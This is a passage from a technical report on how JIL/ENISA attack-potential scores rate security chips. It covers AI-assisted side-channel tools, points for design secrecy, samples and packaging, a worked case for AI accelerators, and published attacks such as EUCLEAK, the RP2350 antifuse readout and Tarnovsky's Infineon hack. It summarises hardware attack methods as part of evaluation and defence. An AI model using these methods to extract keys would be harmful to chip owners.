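The 2013 document classed every focused ion beam and scanning electron microscope as bespoke. By 2020, the low-end versions were classed as specialised. The 2013 text also gave PCs linked across the internet as an example of bespoke equipment, but the 2020 text lists hundreds of linked PCs as specialised. The price limits and the list of tools then stayed the same until at least February 2025, although ENISA expects to update them regularly as the market changes.

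The points for expertise fall when someone turns a research result into a documented procedure or a commercial test bench, because a proficient attacker can then do what used to require an expert. The points for time fall as attackers automate their measurements. They also fall once the certification bodies agree that a technique is mature and stop counting the effort of inventing it.

A few such changes could undo most of the benefit of a countermeasure, even if the chip itself stays the same. Suppose a cheaper ion beam becomes good enough to get through the shield on the 31-point chip. The equipment would then count as specialised, and the score would fall to 27. If better methods also shortened identification to less than a month, the score would fall to 25. If the machine later became so easy to use that a proficient person could repeat the attack, the score would be 23, the same as for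 the chip without a shield.

A score is hard to interpret without its date. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scoring system for attacks that involve reverse engineering a chip. Every rating in that system includes a date because attacks and defences keep changing. A JIL total doesn't include one, so the reader has to find the date in the certificate or the laboratory's report.

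### How much AI reduces the effort

The JIL rating already includes machine learning as one way to model a chip's leakage from a copy with known secrets. ENISA considers such an attack impractical if the attacker cannot carry out the learning phase. Getting a suitable copy to train on can be a greater obstacle than computing power, which adds little to the score because even a high-end graphics card counts as standard equipment.

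AI agents could reduce the effort further by writing the attack software and planning the experiments. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents based on large language models, concludes that they lower the knowledge and cost required for side-channel analysis. Its main example is Yaman's AgentSCA, which it describes as the first use of such an agent in physical side-channel analysis. The model reads a description of the hardware and writes a first measurement script, then revises it using statistics from each test until it has a complete attack. The survey does not give the hours saved by AgentSCA or compare it with a human analyst, so it does not support moving an attack from one category to another.

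*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports measured results for side channels in software. It describes SCAgent, a system that looks for ways an ordinary iPhone app could learn what the user is doing in other apps. A language model proposes possible leaks from the operating system's documentation, and a verification step checks that each one is consistent with the documentation, accessible to an ordinary app and informative enough to be useful. SCAgent found 39 previously unreported ways to measure such leaks. Even without any channel known from earlier research, it identified which of 100 apps was open with 95.0% accuracy and which of 100 websites the user was visiting with 90.1% accuracy.

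SCAgent automated the discovery of new leaks. In a JIL rating, this work belongs to the identification phase and can require an expert. However, Xu and colleagues excluded power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, and they say that physical channels would need new measurement methods, noise models and feasibility checks. Their main results are accuracy figures, which cannot be converted into JIL points for time or expertise.

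It is hard to find public measurements of how much time or skill AI saves in power analysis, fault injection or the reverse engineering of chip images. Hepp and colleagues list deep learning as one way to trace the wiring in electron-microscope images, and a single layer of a chip may require up to 1,000 of these. Someone still has to remove the layers one at a time and photograph each one. The lack of published figures is only weak evidence that the savings are small, because laboratories and certification bodies keep detailed attack descriptions confidential.

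One can still calculate how a given saving would change a score. ENISA's definition of equipment includes software and online services, so an AI agent that anyone can rent cheaply would presumably be standard equipment. If the attack already needs a specialised test bench, the agent would add no points, because only the highest class of equipment counts. Suppose the agent lets a proficient attacker do an expert's work during identification and cuts that phase from more than a month to less than a week. Each change removes 3 points, so an attack that scored 31 would now score 25. The chip's rating would drop from High to Moderate even if repeating the attack were as hard as before.

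The savings are likely to be smaller for attacks that depend on physical work. An AI agent can write the programs that align and filter measurements, which evaluators otherwise have to adapt to each chip. It cannot by itself open a package or replace a skilled ion-beam operator. Researchers could measure the savings by giving two groups with similar training the same chip and test bench, letting only one group use an AI agent, and recording how long each group takes to extract the key.

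## Points for design knowledge, samples and opening the package

The laboratory also awards points for the confidential design information an attack needs, the number of chips it uses up, any special test samples it needs, and how hard the package is to open. Better tools and AI affect these points less. These points depend largely on the developer, who controls access to the design files and decides who receives test chips and whether the certificate covers the package.

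### Design knowledge

The laboratory looks for the most closely guarded piece of information that the attack needs and awards points for its class.

| Class | Who can see the information | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Anyone, or any customer | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted | The developer, and organisations that have signed a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitive | Particular teams at the developer, and outsiders who need it and have a specific contract | 4 | 3 |
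| Critical | Teams with a strict need to know, in physically protected areas; outsiders may consult it but not take it away | 6 | 5 |
| Critical+ | A few individuals, usually only on the developer's premises | 9 | * |
| Not practical | No one directly; only highly secured IT systems hold it | * | * |

The class depends on how well the developer protects the information, so a developer can gain or lose points without changing the chip. Of the shielded chip's 31 points, 2 came from restricted knowledge of its commands. If the developer published the commands, the score would drop to 29 and the chip would fail AVA_VAN.5. If the developer instead limited access to a few teams, the commands would count as sensitive and the score would rise to 33. An attacker who already had the document would have to do the same lab work in each case.

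ENISA justifies the 9 points for critical+ by the size and complexity of modern chip designs. The design databases are huge and readable only with the developer's own tools, so extracting anything useful would take long enough for someone to notice, even with an insider's help. That argument is weaker when the attacker is a state that can recruit several insiders.

The developer gets these points only if the attack needs the information. An attacker who lacks the layout may be able to reconstruct it by photographing the chip layer by layer, and the laboratory would then count that work as time, expertise and equipment. The lowest-scoring attack path decides the level, so keeping the layout secret raises the score only up to the score of the reconstruction path. A design that relies heavily on published material earns 2 points at most.

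Exploitation rarely earns knowledge points, but if every repetition required critical+ information, the asterisk would give the path a High rating.

### The controls behind each class

A developer can earn points for information classed as sensitive or above only if someone inspects the sites that hold it. Labelling a file "critical" is not enough. ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) lists what the inspectors look for. The premises need a detection layer, such as a fence with vibration sensors, and a stop layer, such as a concrete wall. The stop layer has to delay an intruder for longer than the guards or police take to arrive.

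The controls get stricter with each class. Restricted information requires little more than a non-disclosure agreement. Above that level, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) limits access to people who need to know. At the critical level and above, two authorised people should be present whenever anyone handles the material, and entry to the rooms should require two forms of identification, such as a badge and a PIN.

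The rules also cover scrap, because an attacker could use a rejected chip as a sample. One example in ENISA's text is a rolling mill that cuts every edge of each chip three times while a camera records the process. Developers may replace many of the listed measures with their own if they can show that these work as well.

The 2023 edition calls the top class "very critical" and describes "critical" information as known to only a few individuals. The current rating rules reserve that description for critical+. ENISA's download page, *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024), lists version 2 of the document, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that now applies. A class name in an older certificate may therefore refer to a different degree of protection.

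For the rating, the developer's organisation includes every company that helps to develop or produce the product, such as the subcontractor that makes the masks for printing the circuits. If an accelerator company has other firms manufacture and package its chips, their security becomes part of the evaluation, because a design file can leak from any site that holds it. Sharing information with authorised laboratories and certification bodies does not lower its class.

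### How many chips the attack uses

An attack may need several samples because it works only some of the time, because it destroys chips along the way, or because the attacker has to combine information from different units.

| Samples needed | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
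| Not practical | * | * |

The threshold for "not practical" depends on how many units the developer expects to build, which the formulas call *n*:

- For identification, it is 2,000 samples or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower.
- For exploitation, it is 500 samples or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³), whichever is lower.

The logarithms are to base 10, and the laboratory rounds the result down. For 20,000 units, the logarithm is about 4.30. Its square is about 18.5, so the identification threshold is 20,000 divided by 19.5, or 1,025 samples. The cube of the logarithm is about 79.6, so the exploitation threshold is 20,000 divided by 80.6, or 248 samples.

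For 2,000,000 units, the formulas give about 49,100 for identification and 7,960 for exploitation, so the caps of 2,000 and 500 apply instead. The first cap takes effect at a production run of about 45,000 units and the second at about 53,000, above which neither number changes.

A chip's rarity can raise the score considerably. If a developer builds only 1,000 units, the thresholds for an asterisk are 100 samples for identification and 35 for exploitation. An attack that destroys 40 chips each time someone repeats it would then get an asterisk, and so a High rating. The same attack on a chip with a production run of two million would get only 4 exploitation points for samples. A mass-produced accelerator would therefore benefit much less from this rule than a specialised chip made in small numbers.

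### What an expensive chip adds to the score

ENISA tells laboratories to consider how much time and money it takes to obtain samples, but the points depend only on how many samples the attack needs. An attack that needs nine samples gets no points for them, whether they are €1 cards that cost €9 in total or Nvidia Rubin accelerators that would cost $495,000. The accelerator figure assumes the $55,000 that Nvidia plans to charge large cloud companies for each one, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*.

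The previous generation is cheaper, but each accelerator still costs far more than a smartcard. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the 72 accelerators in a B300 rack at about $2.5 million, or roughly $35,000 each.

Even a very expensive attack can count as practical. At $55,000 each, 99 accelerators would cost about $5.4 million and add 2 points to the identification score. To reach the cap, an attacker would have to spend $110 million on 2,000 accelerators in the identification phase, or $27.5 million on 500 each time they repeated the attack.

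Export controls make samples more expensive without changing the score, since a laboratory that needed fewer than ten units would still award zero points for samples. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that one vendor in Shenzhen said he also sells to Russians and Iranians.

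Whether zero is the right value depends on the attacker. Half a million dollars would stop most hobbyists and many university groups, but it is a small expense for a company that wants to remove the restrictions from thousands of accelerators and already owns the chips.

### Open samples and samples with known secrets

Some attacks would take a laboratory too long on the finished product. During a fault attack, for example, a well-protected chip may permanently disable itself before the laboratory finds settings that work. The laboratory can therefore ask the developer for an open sample. It uses this sample to find weak spots quickly and without destroying chips, then returns to the finished product to complete the attack. The developer may relax protections in the sample's firmware but must not change the hardware, because results from different hardware might not apply to the product.

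A sample with known secrets keeps its protections, but the laboratory knows or chooses the key. The laboratory can therefore recover part of the key, check that it is correct, and estimate how long the rest would take instead of finishing the attack. For side-channel attacks that first model a chip's leakage, the laboratory can also use such a sample to build the model.

Special samples add points only in the identification phase. They add 0 points if anyone can get them, 2 if the developer distributes them under a non-disclosure agreement, 5 if the developer limits them to a few controlled teams, and 9 if they never leave the developer's organisation. A sample with known secrets can also be rated "not practical", for instance when the chip generates its own key and even the developer cannot learn it.

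The laboratory then calculates the score twice. One calculation estimates the effort for an attacker who has no special samples. The other uses the effort of the laboratory's own attack, as if the attack had been completed, and adds the points for the samples. The lower total normally counts. ENISA expects the two totals to be close, and asks for further analysis if they are not.

Suppose that a fault attack with an open sample scores 13 points for identification and 10 for exploitation, before any points for the sample. Without the sample, finding the weak spot takes more than a month instead of less, and destroys 50 chips instead of a handful. That adds 2 points for time and 2 for samples, for a total of 27. The final score depends on how the developer handles its open samples:

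| Who can get an open sample | Total with the sample | Total without it | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few controlled teams | 28 | 27 | 27 (Moderate) |
| Anyone under a non-disclosure agreement | 25 | 27 | 25 (Moderate) |
| Anyone | 23 | 27 | 23 (Enhanced-Basic) |

There is one exception to taking the lower total. The path gets a High rating if the attack is impractical without the special sample, the sample is not public, and the developer formally declares that users cannot reach the function in question on a product in the field. If the developer later changes that declaration, the product has to be reassessed. The exception keeps products from failing because of an attack that only a laboratory could carry out, but it also makes the rating depend on the developer's word about hidden functions.

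Some chips accept extra software from anyone who holds the right loading key. If the security documents do not state how the developer protects those keys, the laboratory treats them as public.

### Sibling products

An attacker who cannot get an open sample may be able to buy a sibling product, which is almost as useful. A sibling product is already on the market and shares important features with the evaluated product, but has fewer protections or more functions. The attacker can search for weak spots or train a leakage model on the sibling, then attack the evaluated product.

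When the laboratory uses a feature of an open sample, the developer must check whether any sibling product offers the same feature. If one does, the laboratory adjusts the points for the open sample to reflect how easily an attacker can get the sibling. If anyone can buy the sibling but its usefulness is not public knowledge, the open sample counts as restricted and earns 2 points, instead of the 9 it would earn if it never left the developer.

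Reusing a design therefore carries a risk for accelerator makers. If a company put the same security circuit in its accelerators and in a cheap graphics card, and left a debugging function open on the card, attackers could practise on the card at a small fraction of the accelerator's price. They would have to adapt the results because the circuit's position and surroundings would differ. Even so, the laboratory could no longer assume that only the developer has a suitable practice chip.

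The accelerator itself could also be the training copy. ENISA does not award points for known secrets if the ordinary product already gives the laboratory full control of the input and output data. If one encryption circuit processed both the owner's keys and a governance mechanism's key, the owner could probably use their own keys to model the circuit's leakage. Giving the mechanism a separate circuit that accepts no keys from the owner would prevent this.

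### Opening the package

A package can protect a chip by making it hard to reach, but it earns points only if the developer has included it in the evaluated product. The laboratory then sorts it into one of three levels of preparation effort:

| Effort | Typical package | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Ordinary plastic packages that come off with standard chemicals or tools | 0 | 0 |
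| Medium | Complex stacked packages, passive wire meshes or special resins, with a relatively high risk of destroying the chip | 1 | 2 |
| High | Chips that depend on each other to work, meshes that the chip monitors for damage, or materials with no publicly known removal method | 2 | 4 |

ENISA illustrates the scale with a laser fault attack on the same vulnerable chip in three hypothetical packages. The attack takes less than a month to develop and less than a week to repeat. A proficient attacker can do both with a standard laser setup, which counts as specialised equipment. These factors give 8 points for identification and 10 for exploitation.

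The product scores 18 (Basic) as a bare die (a chip without a package). In the package-on-package version, another packaged chip is on top and the target is between two small circuit boards, with resin in the gaps. The attacker has to remove the upper chip and cut through a board without damaging the target. This counts as medium effort and raises the total to 21 (Enhanced-Basic).

The chip-on-chip version has two chips glued together, with fast, closely spaced connections between them. After separating the chips, the attacker must reconnect them through a purpose-built board. This counts as high effort and raises the total to 24, which is still Enhanced-Basic and one point short of Moderate.

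The package points replace all other points for opening the package, which can make a difficult package look easier to open than it is. ENISA says high-effort packages need multiple experts and rare bespoke tools, yet the chip-on-chip attack is still rated as the work of a proficient person with specialised equipment. If the laboratory scored those experts and tools in the usual way, as "multiple expert" and bespoke in both phases, they would add 13 points instead of 6, and the total would be 31, enough for High. ENISA also expects the attacker to destroy many units while learning to separate the chips, but the example's score is still based on fewer than ten samples.

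Six points can nevertheless decide an evaluation by raising a chip's score from 25 to 31. Laboratories may disagree about when to award them. ENISA considers methods for opening packages less mature than side-channel analysis or fault injection, and says that countries do not yet share a common view of removal methods. The certification body therefore has to decide in each case what counts as a standard method. A package that the attacker has to reverse-engineer only once earns exploitation points only if the rest of the attack still needs at least specialised equipment.

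### An accelerator with stacked memory

A large AI accelerator typically has one or more processor chips next to several stacks of memory chips. All of them are mounted on a silicon interposer, a thin piece of silicon whose fine wiring connects them. Wccftech reports that each Rubin accelerator has 288 GB of stacked memory. None of ENISA's three examples has this layout, so a laboratory would have to reason by analogy, and its answer would depend on which part of the package the attack has to reach.

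The processor lies face down on the interposer, so its back faces the cooler. An attacker who removes the cooler and any lid can aim a laser at the back or measure electromagnetic radiation there without separating the chips. ENISA puts ordinary packages with face-down chips in the low-effort class when the attacker works from the more accessible side, usually the back. A maker could argue for medium effort if thinning such a large chip often cracked it. Otherwise, the vulnerable chip in ENISA's example would still score 18, no matter how hard the interposer is to remove.

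Reaching the front is much harder because the attacker would have to separate the processor from the interposer and then restore thousands of tiny connections. If the security circuit cannot run without the stacked memory, this work resembles the chip-on-chip example and could count as high effort. ENISA tells evaluators to look for ways around such a dependency, such as running external memory at a lower speed. A security circuit that starts up from its own internal memory might not need the stacks, in which case the attacker could destroy them.

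The interposer also hides the connections between the processor and the stacked memory, so an attacker cannot simply attach a signal analyser to them as on a circuit board. Other connections remain accessible. The power supply enters the package from the board, and an attacker may be able to disturb it without opening the package. In the Rubin system, each accompanying central processor has 1.5 TB of memory, which is on separate modules according to Tom's Hardware. The accelerator's package would not protect secrets that pass through those modules.

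A monitored mesh over the back of the processor would raise the effort to high, because the attacker would have to get past it without triggering an alarm. The mesh would also have to let the processor's heat through to the cooler, which is hardly a problem for smartcard designers.

If the maker's security target covers only a security circuit inside the processor, the laboratory awards no points for the interposer, the memory stacks or the mesh. A maker might prefer this narrower target because it could reuse the circuit in other products, and because if the package were included, the security inspection would also have to cover the sites that assemble it. A regulator that wants the package to count toward the rating should require the maker to include it in the evaluated product and specify whether the rating must cover attacks from the back.

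## How the scores fare against real attacks on chips

Laboratories seldom publish their ratings, but researchers have described some attacks on security chips in enough detail for an outsider to score them. If a successful attack scores below the level on the chip's certificate, the laboratory may have given the attack too many points or never considered it, or the attack may have become easier since certification. None of the researchers in the following three cases published a JIL rating, so the points are estimates based on applying the current table to their accounts.

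Published attacks are a biased sample because researchers rarely publicise failed ones. These attacks can show that a rating was too high, but they provide little evidence of ratings that were too low.

### An Infineon security chip, 2010

In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran the chip-security firm Flylogic, told the Black Hat conference how he had read protected data from an Infineon security chip. Infineon sold this family of chips as trusted platform modules, and similar chips went into satellite TV equipment and the Xbox 360. Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk, stripped them layer by layer and photographed each layer to plan a route through an intact chip. A fine wire mesh covered the chip and would disable it if broken. He used a focused ion beam to get past the mesh, then tapped a connection that carried unencrypted instructions.

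*Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010) reports that the attack took six months to work out, while *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) reports about nine. *Black Hat* (Redmondmag, 2010) reports that the reverse engineering would have cost about $200,000 commercially, but that Tarnovsky could then get into another chip in six or seven hours. The estimated points are as follows.

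| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | More than a month, perhaps more than four | 5–6 | Less than a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert, perhaps in several fields | 5–7 | Expert | 4 |
| Design knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | At least ten | 1–3 | Fewer than ten | 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke | 5 | Bespoke | 6 |
| Sum | | 16–21 | | 13 |

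The total is between 29 and 34, so it may or may not reach the 31 points needed for High. Several values are uncertain because the news reports lack detail. The six calendar months may have involved much less than six months of work, and "in bulk" could mean twenty chips or two hundred. A laboratory could also argue that reverse engineering and ion-beam work are separate fields of expertise, or that the electron microscope counts as a second bespoke tool, which would add another 2 points.

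Infineon told Robertson that it knew during testing that such an attack was possible. It said independent tests had found that the attack required so much skill that it was unlikely to affect many users. The scores from those tests are not public, but a pass at the highest level would be consistent with that finding.

The attack is now easier to rate below High, because low-end ion beams no longer count as bespoke equipment. If one of them could do this job, the estimate would fall by 4 points to between 25 and 30, and the same chip could then pass AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5.

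Tarnovsky said his technique would work on every Infineon chip with the same design, so most of the six months' work would not have to be repeated. Infineon's Joerg Borchert called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer", which was true of each repetition. The JIL total does not show how many products the same script would work on.

### One-time-programmable memory in the RP2350

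The RP2350 is a general-purpose microcontroller from Raspberry Pi. It can store its software decryption key in antifuses, memory cells that record a 1 by permanently breaking down a thin insulating layer. Synopsys designed this memory and advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect using physical attack or reverse engineering techniques".

Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), from the security company IOActive, read the memory contents with a focused ion beam in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*. They removed the package and the metal layers above the memory, then used the beam only to take pictures. The beam charges the surface, and the charge drains away through programmed cells but not through blank ones, so the two look different in the image. The method shows bits only in combined pairs. The team expects that to be enough to recover a key, because the neighbouring cells are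 often blank, and where they are not, an attacker could try the remaining possibilities.

They estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the attack on test chips, and one to two days for each target chip. One target chip is enough in theory, but a careful attacker would have a few spares in case of damage. The machine costs several hundred thousand dollars. The University of Washington rents one for $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for staff, so two eight-hour days would cost $5,840.

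In a JIL rating, identification would score 3 points for time, 5 for an expert and 5 for bespoke equipment. Exploitation would score 4, 4 and 6 for the same factors. Public documentation, fewer than ten samples and the test chips add no points. The test chips add none because anyone can buy a blank RP2350 and program it. The estimated total is 27, or Moderate. If a laboratory counted the machine as specialised because it is so easy to rent, the total would be 23, or Enhanced-Basic.

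In this case the error was the common belief that antifuses were much harder to read than other memory, as manufacturers had claimed for years. Zonenberg and colleagues call this untrue in a companion paper, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025). The imaging technique was already established in semiconductor failure analysis, and they think it would probably work on other antifuse memories. A laboratory that shared the belief could have dismissed the path by argument alone, and the path would never have received a score.

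There were other ways into the chip besides the ion beam, and some may have been easier. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, an account of the company's public contest to break the chip, reports that nobody claimed the prize by the first deadline. Raspberry Pi then extended the contest by a few months, doubled the prize to $20,000 and received four valid entries. A laboratory that had stopped at the first deadline would have reported no successful attack.

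*Security through Transparency*, a research paper, describes five attacks on the mechanism that makes the chip run only approved software, using voltage, electromagnetic and laser faults. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that one contestant built his own laser system, and that such systems now cost less than €1,000. A tool at that price would count as standard equipment.

If the laser attack took an expert more than a month to develop and a proficient attacker could repeat it within a week, it would score 11 points for identification and 8 for exploitation. Its total of 19 would be only Basic, 8 points below the ion-beam attack's. If unapproved software can read the key, the laser attack's lower score determines the chip's rating, regardless of how accurately the ion-beam attack is scored.

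### EUCLEAK, a flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a side-channel attack on Infineon's cryptographic library, which signs messages with ECDSA, a widely used digital signature scheme. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the secret key. The time taken by part of the calculation on this number depended on its value, and the differences were visible in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had disguised the number by multiplying it by a random mask, but the mask was too small. According to Roche, Infineon's fix is a larger mask.

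Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, wanted to attack the YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts. A YubiKey's owner cannot choose or see its keys, so Roche first practised on a cheap smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, into which he could load keys of his own. The smartcard served as what ENISA calls a sibling product. Once he understood Infineon's cryptographic library, he needed only a few minutes of measurements from a YubiKey. The analysis then took about 24 hours, which he thinks more engineering could cut to less than one hour.

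The project lasted two years, with long pauses. The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey, Roche used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he is confident that the cheaper one would have been good enough.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | More than a month, perhaps more than four | 5–6 | About a day | 3–4 |
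| Expertise | Expert, perhaps in several fields | 5–7 | Proficient or expert | 2–4 |
| Design knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than ten | 0 | Fewer than ten | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard or specialised | 1–3 | Standard or specialised | 2–4 |
| Sum | | 11–16 | | 7–12 |

The estimated total is between 18 and 28 points, below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. If better software cut the total time to repeat the attack to under an hour, the lowest estimate would fall to 15, which is too low for any rating.

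A published example supports the estimate. *Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015) rates a side-channel attack that extracts an encryption key from a secure chip. The attack gets 17 points for identification and 9 for exploitation, a total of 26, so the chip fails. Six of those points are for critical design information. Roche had no such information, but he needed more than a month, longer than Thiebeauld's attacker needs. Removing the 6 points and adding 2 for the extra time gives 22, near the middle of the range.

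Roche counts about 80 evaluations of the affected chips and library between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for trusted platform modules and AVA_VAN.5 for the rest. Most likely, the laboratories never found the attack path. Someone may instead have noticed the varying times and wrongly concluded that the mask made them harmless. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the detailed evaluation reports are confidential.

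Eighty evaluations also amount to far fewer than eighty independent searches, because a laboratory has little reason to start from scratch when it re-examines a familiar product. One chip on Roche's list received five certificates between 2012 and 2020. Each evaluation was also short compared with a project that its author abandoned and resumed over two years.

The state of the art only partly excuses this miss. To Roche's knowledge, nobody had previously shown a side-channel attack on this version of the algorithm, and an earlier academic paper had described it as safe. But he needed no new kind of instrument, and he first suspected a flaw because the operation's running time visibly varied. A similar miss had already come to light in 2021, when NinjaLab reported a side channel in older security chips from NXP, another large manufacturer, that took about ten hours of access to exploit.

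*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced EUCLEAK after a request in late 2024, within months of its publication. The exploitation phase is meant to represent this situation, in which others follow a published method.

### Do different raters reach the same score?

Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, show how much a score can change even when the chip stays the same. They examine the attack-potential table in ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. The table has a single phase and uses the following points.

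| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Design knowledge | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

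The labels describe how feasible the attack is, so a higher total gets a lower label, the reverse of the JIL table. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Breier and Hou rate four attacks on car electronics that lack special countermeasures, first for the attacker who develops the attack and then for followers who already know how it works. A follower may be someone who owns the car or has bought a spare part, a repair shop worker, or a stranger with brief access.

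| Attack | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower, unlimited access | Follower in a repair shop | Follower with brief access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading memory through an open debugging port | 4 (high) | 3 (high) | 7 (high) | 13 (high) |
| Voltage fault on an access check | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 12 (high) | 18 (medium) |
| Power analysis of an unprotected cipher | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 12 (high) | 18 (medium) |
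| Electromagnetic fault on a software check | 27 (very low) | 11 (high) | 15 (medium) | 21 (low) |

The electromagnetic fault attack receives all four ratings. The follower with the same access differs from the first attacker only in the time needed, which falls from as much as six months to as little as a week and lowers the score by 16 points. Much of that drop comes from one very large step in the table. If the first attacker had finished within a month, the score would have been 14 instead of 27.

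These figures are Breier and Hou's own reference values, and the two have not measured whether other analysts would agree with them. The spread comes from the choice of attacker, which the standard leaves open. The JIL rating largely removes that choice because it always includes both the first attacker and a follower, and has no factor for how long a stranger can handle the device. Under the same assumptions, the electromagnetic attack would score 13 or 14 for identification and 12 for exploitation, so it would be rated Moderate whoever held the chip.

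Practitioners in the car industry had complained earlier. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) drew on the first months of using the standard at a large parts supplier. According to Breier and Hou's summary, it found that ratings were inconsistent and often unrealistic, and that analysts understood the window of opportunity in very different ways. These complaints come from experienced users, but they have an obvious interest in how customers rate their products, and the JIL table does not use window of opportunity as a factor.

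Direct tests of whether scorers agree are easier to find for a related scheme, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws in IT systems from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) compared how CVSS users scored widespread types of vulnerability. The participants did not score any of the cases consistently, and a follow-up found that the same person's scores changed over time. Personal characteristics explained little of the inconsistency. Most participants still viewed CVSS positively.

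The CVSS result suggests that defined categories and written instructions are not enough to make raters agree. JIL raters may disagree less than the CVSS raters did, because they are specialists and a certification body reviews their work.

A score may not be useful even if all raters agree on it. Breier and Hou calculate that the CVSS-based method in the automotive standard rates every attack that needs physical access as very low in feasibility. Extracting a shared key through an open debugging port therefore gets the same rating as extracting a key from an evaluated security chip. EUCLEAK received a CVSS score of 4.9 (medium), according to heise's *Yubikey cloning attack*, although the attack would make a chip fail AVA_VAN.5.

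For the Common Criteria, the nearest evidence comes from interviews. Participants in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) acknowledged visible differences between American and European practice and said that consistency was especially hard for complex systems. The study also warns that developers might respond by looking for lenient laboratories. The interviews show that insiders recognise a problem, but they don't measure how many points ratings differ by. Public studies in which two laboratories rate the same attack on the same chip with the JIL table are hard to find.

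Such a study would have to compare the laboratories' attacks as well as their scoring. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, by Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, including staff of the chipmaker NXP and the card maker Idemia, argues that how well a side-channel evaluation captures a product's true security depends on how close the laboratory's attack is to the best possible one. Two laboratories that both choose a poor method could therefore agree on a score that is much too high.

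### How the schemes keep ratings consistent

The certification schemes limit disagreement through the certification bodies' reviews, confidential rated examples, and the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup, which keeps the table and the list of attacks current. Thiebeauld, who ran a security company, credited this process with raising security levels and giving experts almost a common language.

The subgroup also responds to research. After a side-channel attack, a laboratory often has only partial information about a key and must estimate how many candidates an attacker would still have to try. *Characterisation and Estimation of the Key* reports that these estimates vary enormously in the range where trying the candidates is practical. An error in the estimate could move an attack from "less than a week" to "more than a month", or the reverse. The subgroup set up a working group on the problem.

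Shared examples would probably have narrowed the range of scores for Tarnovsky's attack, since they could settle whether his work counts as one field of expertise or two. Periodic reassessment accounts for ion beams getting cheaper. Thiebeauld stressed that a certificate is valid only on the day of issue, and that a failed renewal is hard to manage once the product is in use.

None of these measures helps much with an attack that nobody has thought of. The Infineon chips went through repeated certification and almost 30 reviews of changes to certified products, but the evaluators missed the flaw each time. The schemes worked better once the flaw was reported. Roche informed Infineon and the German and French certification bodies in April 2024, and by late July Infineon had a working patch. The company offered him a patched chip to test, but he declined because he could not verify the fix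 without the source code, which the evaluation laboratories can see.

Owners usually cannot update the library in a chip they already have, so the patch mainly protects new products. A certification body can correct a certificate long before anyone replaces the chips it covers.

### Comparing attacks without adding points

Breier and Hou propose a comparison that avoids some of the arguments over points. One attack path "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no higher level of any factor (time, expertise, design knowledge, window of opportunity or equipment). The analyst only has to rank the levels within each factor, without deciding whether an expert is worth 5 points or 6. The dominating path will be at least as easy under any table in which harder levels never get fewer points.

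Suppose an attacker can recover a key either by power analysis or through an open debugging port. Using the port takes no more time, skill or equipment, so that attack dominates power analysis, and a laboratory would waste effort by measuring the chip's resistance to power analysis first. Breier and Hou call this dominance remediable because the developer can close the port. The analyst then has to consider power analysis again. If the developer cannot remove the easier path, they call the dominance inherent, and the harder attack adds no further risk.

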